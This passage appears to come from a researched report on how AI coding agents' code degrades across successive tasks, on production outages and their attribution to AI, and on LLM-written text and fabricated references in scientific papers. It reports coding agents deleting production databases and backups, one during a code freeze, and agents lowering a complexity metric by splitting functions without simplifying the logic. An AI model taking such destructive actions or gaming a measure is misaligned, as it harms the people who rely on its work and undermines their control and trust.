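Only C is above 10, so erosion is 120/200, or 0.60. An agent then adds a feature by putting three more branches and 21 more lines into C. C's complexity rises to 15 and its length to 121 lines, so its mass becomes 15 × 11 = 165 and erosion rises to 165/245, or 0.67. If the agent had put the same three branches into a new function of 21 lines, that function would have had a complexity of 4 and a mass of about 18, and erosion would have fallen to 0.55.

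The cutoff makes the measure change abruptly in a small program. If C had a complexity of 10 instead of 12, erosion would be zero, and adding one "if" would raise it to 0.58.

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that copy other code in it or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that does both counts once. If 300 lines of a 1,000-line program match a pattern and 150 are copies, with 50 lines doing both, verbosity is 0.40.

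### How the code changed from one checkpoint to the next

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models with a short prompt that told them only to solve the specification and keep a list of the packages they used. No model solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, met the strict standard at 14.8% of checkpoints and passed the core tests at 66.8%.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines at the first checkpoint, using a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, the function had 240 lines, and its complexity had grown from 13 to 92. The model had replaced the library with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, and had never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

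The cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, and the share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The later specifications may be harder, and the benchmark never runs them from a clean starting point, so these results do not show that the deteriorating code caused the failures.

To see whether human code deteriorates in the same way, the researchers computed both measures for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The human projects had an average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. The popularity of the human projects made little difference. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects whose histories the researchers compared.

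The researchers also report that erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the established projects. That ratio is less meaningful than the difference in levels, because it compares one checkpoint with the gap between two sampled commits, which may not represent equal amounts of work. Even the difference in levels is between short programs that agents wrote from scratch and established projects of very different kinds.

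A high verbosity score can also result from a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate file for each model architecture and repeat code across those files.

### Instructions to write clean code, and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues tested two prompts that asked for better code. One listed habits to avoid, such as very large functions and needless defensive checks. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then restructure it. The paper is inconsistent about how much these prompts helped at the start of a problem. The abstract gives reductions of up to a third in both erosion and verbosity, while the main text gives up to 62% for erosion and 35% for verbosity. The table of averages over whole runs is clearer, and shows that with the list of bad habits, erosion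 fell from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

The code still deteriorated from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate, except for GPT-5.4's, which improved with the list of bad habits. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list and to 8.2% with planning.

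Starting with less erosion can still help. Agents' erosion grew by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint, so at that rate it would take more than ten checkpoints to cancel a reduction of 0.28, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. In a program that people extend for years, the rate of growth would matter much more.

Newer models solve slightly more of the benchmark. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score on the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research. Astra solved 32 of the 196 checkpoints (16.3%), three more than GPT-5.5, and another run could easily change a gap that small. In June, Snorkel AI had listed GPT-5.5 first with 28. The leaderboard ranks runs by isolated score, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears above Astra despite its lower strict score.

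| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
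| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |

Newer models do not consistently produce less erosion. Both GPT-6 models had higher erosion than GPT-5.5, and Opus 5.5 improved considerably on Opus 4.7 at extra high effort but only slightly at medium. Verbosity looks better in the newer models, especially Astra. For all three models that the table lists at two effort settings, the higher setting gave cleaner code at two to four times the cost, and for two of them it also gave a lower strict score.

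The leaderboard does not show which prompt each run used. Its lowest erosion score, 0.28, comes from a GPT-5.4 run whose figures match those of the paper's run whose prompt included the list of bad habits, so it would be a mistake to treat that score as the model's ordinary behaviour. GPT-5.5's verbosity was 0.27 in the June copy of the leaderboard and 0.32 in the November copy, probably because the scoring rules changed, so scores from different dates are not comparable.

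### Separating inherited faults from harder tasks

Other experiments use real projects instead of programs written from scratch. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, rebuilt the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. Agents worked through the milestones in order of dependency, building on their own earlier code. Models that score above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38%, and the highest share of milestones fully completed was 13.4%. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but did not prevent regressions, which are faults in behaviour that used to work. These accumulated faster than the agents repaired them and eventually stopped progress.

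Agents rarely notice such faults by themselves. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks in which a feature grows over two to ten stages. After a failed stage, the agents missed the earlier error about 95% of the time, and the tests they wrote rarely checked earlier stages. Even tests that do check them may not help, because agents' tests can contain the same errors as their code, according to earlier research cited in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026).

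A single sequence of tasks cannot show how much of the decline comes from the inherited code and how much from the difficulty of the later tasks. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running each later task twice. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes once from the developers' code up to that point and once from its own earlier work, with the same instructions and hidden tests. In one project, an agent's first change split its input into lines in a way that failed the tests. The agent reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed again, although it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

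The researchers tested five coding systems with two models each, giving 1,996 pairs of runs. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Both runs start from identical code at the first change, so the gap there, which was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, is a check on chance differences. The disadvantage grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

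When a task counted as solved only if the tests from earlier tasks also passed, the gap widened to 14.0 points. Almost all of it came from cases in which the agent's own code already failed some earlier test before the new task began:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Solved from the developers' code | Solved from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
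| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row follows from the definition of success, which an agent cannot meet if it leaves an old fault unrepaired. But even judged on the new task alone, the agents succeeded 7.6 points less often in those cases. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents pass on unrepaired faults, and that agent code without such faults is as good a starting point as the developers' code. The data support the second conclusion less firmly. Where the earlier tests passed, the agents' success rate on the new task alone was 1.4 points lower when they started from their own code, with an interval from 4.0 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

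The faults may also be harder to notice in this experiment than in practice, because the agents never saw the tests that their earlier code failed, while a real project would keep such tests and run them on every change. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next agent inherited missing work as well as bad code.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is another paired experiment, comparing agent and human versions of code that passed the same existing tests. An agent first rewrote function bodies that had been removed from real projects, working from a description. An agent then had to resolve a real issue in the project, starting from either the rewritten functions or the original human ones. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse when starting from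 agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, and as well or better in the other four.

The agents' code differed from the human code in ways that the existing tests did not detect. An agent's function might reject an input that the human version accepted, or return nothing where the human version reported an error. When an agent had changed this kind of behaviour, the odds that only the run on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. Such differences could accumulate unnoticed if each new agent builds on the altered behaviour. However, when the researchers used a model to trace the failing tests, it attributed only about a fifth of them to the altered behaviour. Their models were older than Pan and colleagues', which may account for some of the difference between the two results.

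### Whether complexity predicts later failure

Reducing erosion is worth the effort if eroded code makes later work fail or cost more. Orlanski and colleagues checked their data for both effects. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). The number of lines in the program predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better than erosion did, with a correlation of 0.502 compared with 0.167. Changing the cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference.

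A more direct test is to reduce erosion with a tool and see whether agents then do better. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents a short report after each turn in which they changed code, listing every changed function with a complexity above 6. Another version of the report also listed changed lines that the agents' own tests did not run. The comparison group received a general reminder without measurements. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the reports kept average erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, while GPT-6 Luna, one of the four models, reached 0.70 with the reminder alone.

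The agents' programs did not become more correct as a result. With both kinds of feedback, the share of hidden tests passed was 1.7 percentage points lower on average across the four models. The interval ran from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 higher, and a second statistical method suggested a small loss.

Part of the explanation is that agents can lower erosion by splitting up functions. In the three-function example, splitting C into two 50-line functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion from 0.60 to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. Those three models' programs did become somewhat simpler, with 14% to 21% fewer branches in total.

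Pan et al. and Patel et al. also found that standard measures of complexity did not predict which agent code would cause trouble for the next agent. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that, over a few tasks on a small program, agents fail mainly because of errors in the inherited code's behavior, and much less because the code is tangled. Errors such as misread specifications and missed special cases can occur even in simple code.

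Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in larger programs, and argue that existing benchmarks are too small to show it. The projects in Pan and colleagues' experiment have a median of 1,744 lines, and a SlopCodeBench program goes through at most eight rounds of change. The field study of projects that adopted Cursor found that development slowed after complexity rose, but both people and agents worked on those projects. An agent can load a 240-line function at once and trace its branches quickly, so a tangled program may mainly be a problem for the people who have to understand it.

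None of these experiments measures that burden. The benchmarks include no reviewers who send changes back or colleagues who remember why earlier changes were made. Patel and colleagues considered having human programmers continue from the agents' code, but this would have required many programmers, whose familiarity with each project would have been hard to control.

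## Outages and security flaws in production software

If AI contributions are already making large systems worse, the damage should eventually appear as outages, lost data and break-ins in production software. Nobody depended on the programs in the experiments above, so their failures harmed no one. Companies that run production software record its failures, but they rarely note whether AI played a part.

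### Why outages are hard to attribute

An outage usually requires a fault, a trigger and a failed safeguard, and different people may be responsible for each. The fault itself can have several contributors, for instance when an agent writes a function, a programmer edits it and a second model approves it.

As with flaws, more changes mean more outages even if the quality of the changes stays the same. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 500 causes an outage, so it has two outages a month. Coding agents then add 2,000 equally safe changes a month. The company now has six outages a month, four of them from AI-written changes. Its customers see three times as many outages as before it adopted AI, even though the company can accurately report that its AI-written code is as safe as its human-written code.

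If unrepaired flaws were accumulating, a change of a given size and kind would become more likely to cause an outage over time, whoever wrote it. Detecting this would require years of records that link each change to its author and its consequences.

Public counts of outages are much cruder. Control Plane, a cloud-platform company, tracks significant outages at Cloudflare and at the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, notes that 19 of the 63 outages the company has listed since 2020 happened in 2026. The earlier years average about seven each, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the outages began with a change, but that would be expected from more changes as well as from worse ones. The tracker may also have recorded recent outages more completely than old ones.

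### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for almost a day, and on the following afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all departures in the United States for more than four hours. Many people suspected a cyberattack or an out-of-control AI system.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the email outage to a latent defect in Windows, in a configuration that Microsoft used on its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to email and other services. The defect came from a fix for an earlier problem, which Microsoft sent to these servers in July. Information Age, which obtained the company's preliminary report, says in *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) that the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without any visible effect.

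The faulty code made tasks wait in line for a resource that only one could use at a time. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* explains that the problem grew worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker hardware. The fix passed those tests and a gradual release over several weeks.

On 12 November, three conditions coincided. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, had moved to the gateway that also handles email. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was offline, so each remaining server had about 16% more work. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and it would have caused no disruption without the defect. When the first servers stopped responding, an automatic system moved their users to healthy servers, which then became overloaded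 too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. At the same total load, the others would have had to carry over five times their usual share.

Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not because of "a separate issue", according to a Microsoft executive quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Even a complete record of who wrote the July fix would therefore explain only part of the outage.

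The fix was also too old for Microsoft's usual methods of reversing a change, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* describes how they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Waiting traffic overwhelmed many of the servers that came back. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

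*Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*, in Hindustan Times, quotes Microsoft's statement on 13 November that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents." Microsoft was then blaming an earlier network capacity upgrade, and it named the July fix only days later. According to El Cronista, Microsoft also ruled out AI tools when it published its final report. The denial is the company's own, and Microsoft sells AI coding tools, but its account explains the outage without them. The flaw entered with an approved repair and stayed dormant for months until the right conditions arose, which makes it a clear case of accumulation under ordinary engineering.

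The grounding of flights also began with routine work. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a technician from the contractor L3Harris failed to install a new router in Arkansas on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November and forced the configuration through, unaware that the fibre line had a fault. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. Radar and communications became unreliable at times in 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

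Accounts of what caused the outage differ. The FAA's administrator blamed a bad installation and an improper configuration, while L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* also cites an unnecessary setting that was on by default, and quotes the manufacturer's chief executive as insisting that the router worked as intended. The article gives no indication that AI was to blame.

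Sixty-eight similar routers had already gone into service without trouble, so the FAA did not consider this installation especially risky. Even if one in 50 such installations failed, 68 in a row would succeed about a quarter of the time. A long run of accepted changes is weak evidence that the next one is safe, especially if the earlier sites did not have the same combination of faulty fibre and copper backup.

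### Evidence that points to AI

The *Financial Times* linked outages in Amazon's retail business in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes. According to Woodruff, Amazon issued a correction saying that none of the outages resulted from AI-written code. Both claims could be true, because an engineer who follows wrong advice from an AI system, or lets an agent change a setting, can cause an outage without any AI-written code. Amazon has records that could show whether AI contributed, but it has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells AI coding tools.

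Woodruff believes that unreviewed AI code is becoming dangerous, but he accepts that the best argument against him is that nobody can point to an outage that AI-written code caused. He cites two cases in which agents destroyed data directly. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. In April 2026, another agent deleted a startup's production database and all its volume backups in nine seconds. Each of these serious failures came from a single run that had permission to destroy the data, not from an accumulation of small changes, and could have happened in a well-maintained system too.

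Google's DORA programme surveys software professionals about how their teams work. In its 2025 edition, as Woodruff summarises it, teams that used more AI delivered more software but had less stable delivery. DORA measures stability largely by rates, such as the share of releases that need an immediate repair, so more releases alone cannot explain the lower stability. Larger releases could explain it, just as longer pull requests are more likely to contain a risky pattern. The teams also chose how much AI to use, so those under the most pressure to deliver may both use more AI and break more things.

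Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported a much larger effect from data on about 22,000 developers. In teams with high AI adoption, production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and the median review time rose about fivefold. Larger pull requests probably explain some of the increase in incidents. If every line were equally risky, the growth in median pull request size that He and colleagues found at one company would raise incidents per pull request by about 74%, leaving most of Faros's increase unexplained. The rest could come from worse code, weaker review or more complete recording of incidents.

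Surveys by companies that sell testing and debugging tools are weaker evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders that Undo, a debugging company, ran in July and August 2026. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. Undo benefits if managers worry about bugs, and it chose companies with complex codebases and mission-critical software. The respondents also reported what they believed had caused an incident, and nobody checked whether they were right.

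A company's report that AI was involved in at least one of its incidents, even if accurate, is weak evidence that AI code is worse. Suppose AI is involved in 30% of a large company's changes, and those changes are exactly as risky as the others. If the company has five incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 83%.

TechRadar's *The visibility gap that's smuggling risk into AI code* (2026) is an opinion piece by an executive at CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools. It relies on a survey of more than 200 technology leaders, 81% of whom reported more production problems tied to AI-generated code. An increase is almost unavoidable for a company that had no AI code a few years ago, because it had no such problems then. The article also cites an unnamed study from June in which incidents per code change more than tripled. This may be the Faros result again,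 so it does not count as independent confirmation.

### Counting vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Public lists of security vulnerabilities describe specific flaws, but counts of the flaws introduced by AI are still uncertain. To link an entry to AI, a researcher has to find the commit that fixed the flaw, trace the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them, and look for a label left by an AI tool. Like any search for labels, this method misses autocomplete and unlabelled agent work. It can also wrongly attribute a flaw to AI if an agent moved or reformatted a function that a person had written.

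A rising count of vulnerabilities in AI code does not necessarily mean that AI code is less secure than human code. Suppose a program grew by the same amount every year for ten years, and AI wrote half of the last year's code, or 5% of the whole. If all the code is equally flawed and people search all of it equally hard, 5% of newly found vulnerabilities will be in AI code, up from none a year earlier. A share well above 5% would suggest that the AI code is less secure, unless researchers were searching the new code harder than the old.

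### Repairing old flaws with AI

AI systems also find flaws in code that people wrote long ago. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, connects tools such as Anthropic's Mythos model with a sharp rise in security repairs. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Petri's *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 84 fixes for March, and Petri (2026) reports 138 for May. Publications do not always count the same products, but that is very unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

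Each repair is also a change that can break something. The *Journal* attributes the wave of outages in November to the large number of such changes that AI-led bug-finding has produced. That may be true of some failures, but it does not fit the two described above. The flight stoppage began with new hardware, and Microsoft denied any connection with AI.

Still, making many more repairs could cause more outages while making software safer. Suppose one repair in 100 introduces a new fault. With 170 repairs a month, Microsoft would add about two faults, and with 1,400 it would add 14. Users would notice about eight times as many breakages, but each update of 1,400 repairs would leave the software with 1,386 fewer faults.

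Whether the total is falling also depends on how many flaws new code adds in the same month, and those remain uncounted until somebody finds them. A large number of repairs shows only that there were many flaws to find. The number remaining can be estimated by comparing two searches. If each finds 1,000 flaws and 500 are the same, the program has about 2,000 findable flaws (1,000 × 1,000 / 500). The searches have found 1,500 of them, so about 500 remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two similar AI systems would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

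Attackers can use AI to search for flaws too, which puts pressure on companies to release repairs faster. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, citing internal memos that Reuters obtained, reports that Microsoft aims to deploy urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection. An earlier fix took five or six days. A slower release can catch faults that appear within a day or two, but it would not have caught the July defect, which caused no visible trouble for months.

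The number of flaws may also be shrinking in a few heavily maintained products while it grows in thousands of smaller programs. Microsoft can pay people to test and release 1,400 repairs, but a small open-source project may receive a long list of flaws and have nobody to fix them. In the public projects that Liu and colleagues studied, AI commits added more security warnings than they removed, although attackers could not use many of the flaws behind such warnings.

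## AI-written text in scientific papers

The scientific literature is a shared system, much like a codebase. Researchers add papers one at a time, usually after a moderator or referee has looked at them, and later papers cite and rely on earlier ones. But a paper has no commit history, and many authors who use an LLM do not disclose it. No one can be certain from a single text whether a model helped write it, so researchers estimate the share of such texts in a whole collection of papers.

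### Estimating a share without classifying any one paper

Suppose a word appeared in 2% of abstracts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and appears in 12% now. If it would still appear in 2% without LLMs, then LLMs must have been used on at least 10% of abstracts. This surplus is called excess vocabulary. The true share could be much higher, because LLMs don't add the word to every abstract they are used on.

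A mixture estimate tries to supply the missing number. Let *p* be the word's frequency in human abstracts, *m* its frequency in LLM abstracts, and *a* the share of abstracts that come from an LLM. The frequency in the whole collection is

*q* = (1 − *a*) *p* + *a* *m*

If LLM abstracts contain the word 22% of the time, a frequency of 12% means that *a*, the share of LLM abstracts, is 50%, but if they contain it 42% of the time, *a* is only 25%. Real studies fit *a* to many words at once and estimate *m*, the frequency of each word in LLM abstracts, by asking a model to write or rewrite abstracts, so the result depends on the model and the request. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points out that two teams estimated 35% and 18% for the same kind of computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

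Their own method needs no samples of LLM text. Since *m* cannot exceed 100%, *a* must be at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). If its earlier trend had continued, the word "these" would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 (*p*), but it appeared in 50% (*q*). The gap is 17 percentage points, and the formula gives a minimum of 25% for *a*. To bring *m* close to 100%, they count the papers that contain at least one word from a long list, because an LLM that has worked on a text will probably have left at least one of those words in it. If the list is too long, nearly every human paper contains one too and an increase becomes hard to see, so they tried lists of different lengths and kept the one with the highest reliable result.

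The method was accurate to within two percentage points on simulated data. But the simulation kept human vocabulary fixed, while the real estimate assumes that the 2018 to 2022 trend would have continued to 2025. In one version of the analysis, 95% of the 2025 papers contained a listed word, and the resulting estimate of 68% implies that about 84% would have done so without LLMs. If people had adopted enough of this vocabulary in their own writing to raise that 84% to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues think that such changes are smaller and slower than the effect of LLM editing. Some authors now avoid the telltale words, which lowers the estimate.

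Word lists also go out of date. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from one publisher, MDPI, for 80 terms associated with LLMs. The share of articles containing "delve" rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 4.9% in 2024, then fell to 2.1% in 2025. A researcher who tracked only that word would conclude that LLM use had more than halved. But from 2024 to 2025, the share containing "underscores" rose from 15.6% to 22.8%. Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025, probably because models changed or authors learned to remove them.

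The third method is to label each paper with a classifier and count the labels. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used the commercial classifier Pangram alongside a mixture estimate. They tested both on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM. Pangram flagged none of them. The mixture estimate wrongly attributed 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of literature reviews to LLMs, so they corrected its estimates for later papers to account for these errors. Nobody can run the same test on papers from 2025, because nobody knows which of them are free of LLM text.

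All three methods have trouble telling AI editing from AI drafting, because both leave some of the same words. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked models to rewrite sentences from papers for various purposes. When asked to make a sentence about participants' schooling, drinking and smoking more convincing to reviewers, the model kept every number but replaced "Additionally" with "Notably", one of Thelwall and Kousha's 80 terms. The same words can therefore appear in a paper whether its author did all the research and the first draft or did neither.

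Judging by surveys, researchers have used AI more often to edit papers than to draft them. In a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Models could not yet reliably draft long texts then, so the balance may have shifted since.

### Why the estimates range from 13.5% to 89%

The lowest figure in the table comes from an earlier study of 15 million abstracts by Kobak and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues summarise. The other biomedical figures come from Holzwarth and colleagues, who analysed open-access papers in the PubMed Central archive. The computer-science figures come from Elazar and Antoniak and cover arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints, papers that may not have been peer reviewed.

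| Papers | Period | Method | LLM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Excess vocabulary, simple gap | At least 13.5% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Excess vocabulary, list of words | 31% |
| Biomedical full papers | 2024 | Excess vocabulary, list of words | 52% |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | Excess vocabulary, list of words | 68% |
| Biomedical full papers | December 2025 | Excess vocabulary, list of words | 89% |
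| Computer science, ordinary papers | 2025 | Mixture | 18.9% |
| Computer science, ordinary papers | 2025 | Classifier | 23.3% |
| Computer science, reviews | 2025 | Mixture | 28.2% |
| Computer science, reviews | 2025 | Classifier | 43.3% |

The 2024 figures are out of date because use grew quickly. The first two rows, both for 2024, are consistent because the simple gap is only a minimum. Full papers give higher figures than abstracts because a longer text has more places where an author might use a model and the model might leave a marker word. In December 2025, 32% of random 255-word passages from Methods sections showed signs of LLM use, compared with 54% of whole Methods sections. Discussion sections had the highest rate, at 68% of passages.

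Computer scientists probably don't use LLMs less than biomedical researchers, even though the computer-science figures are lower. In an earlier mixture study, which Holzwarth and colleagues also list, the share was 23% for computer-science abstracts and 9% for abstracts in the Nature group of journals in September 2024. Most of the difference in the table probably comes from the methods. The excess-vocabulary method can count a paper because of a single telltale word, while a mixture estimate tends to count a lightly edited abstract as only a small amount of LLM text, and a classifier may label it human. The 89% is therefore the share of biomedical papers that an LLM helped write or edit, even slightly, and does not mean that LLMs wrote 89% of the biomedical literature.

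The share also varies with the country where the first author works. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated it at 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the United Kingdom. A collection with a larger proportion of South Korean papers would therefore have a higher share even if its authors used AI no more than others in their countries.

A higher share of LLM-generated papers also does not always mean a larger number of them. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished reviews and position papers in computer science, citing the prevalence of LLM text. Elazar and Antoniak confirmed that the share was higher in those papers, but ordinary papers are so much more common that they included nearly six times as many LLM-generated papers as reviews did. The rule therefore leaves most LLM-generated papers unaffected, but it could remove about half of all papers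 on computers and society, where reviews are common.

### More papers, and less to learn from their prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They found each author's first abstract with signs of LLM wording, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who showed no such signs. LLM users posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

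These gains may be overestimated. Researchers are more likely to produce their first paper with detectable AI text when they are submitting many papers, so the busy period itself could explain part of the apparent effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. However, their data end before models could search the literature and run analyses, and later tools may have larger effects.

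The gains were largest among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43.0% and 89.3% more papers, depending on the archive. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was 23.7% to 46.2%. Names and addresses are crude substitutes for first language, but the pattern fits the LLM use that researchers report. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without an English-speaking majority showed signs of LLM use, compared with 37% from countries with one.

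AI translation and polishing substantially help researchers. A chemist who writes good English slowly can spend the saved weeks on chemistry, and a referee who no longer struggles with the grammar can judge the experiment. Thelwall and Kousha welcome these uses for lowering an old language barrier. They worry about fields where use seems low, such as the life sciences, and suggest that authors there may need better tools, for instance ones that translate complex formulae reliably.

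However, polished prose has become a worse guide to the quality of the research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex each abstract was, mainly by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

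Writing style was always an imperfect clue to a paper's quality, but an editor could get it from the first page. Without it, somebody has to read more of each paper while more papers are arriving. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will turn to authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would take away some of what newcomers and non-native writers have gained. Some referees also use LLMs to write their reviews, which doesn't necessarily replace the information that style used to provide.

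### Similar words, and perhaps similar topics

Papers from different countries are becoming more alike in vocabulary. In 2022, 92% of biomedical papers from countries with an English-speaking majority contained a word from Holzwarth and colleagues' list, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. Some of this convergence is due to a lower language barrier, because many of the listed words are uncommon ones that native speakers already used more. It does not show that the papers' ideas are converging.

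The evidence on what researchers read and cite is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues used Microsoft's addition of an LLM to Bing in February 2023 as a natural experiment. After the change, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often than visitors from Google, and also opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors who had started using LLMs were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect was not significant on SSRN. The works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited.

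By contrast, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which LLMs favoured highly cited papers even more than people do. The two results may describe different uses, since a model with a search engine can find obscure papers, while one answering from memory is more likely to cite papers that appeared often in its training data. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers AI tools in research generally, so any narrowing it finds need not come from LLM-written text.

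### References to papers that do not exist

An LLM asked for references may invent some. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* cites a 2023 test in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. Authors can catch fabricated references by looking each one up, but many evidently do not.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases, then looked up any they couldn't find in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of a misprint or an obscure source, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before LLMs. As with excess vocabulary, they did not classify any single reference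 as fabricated.

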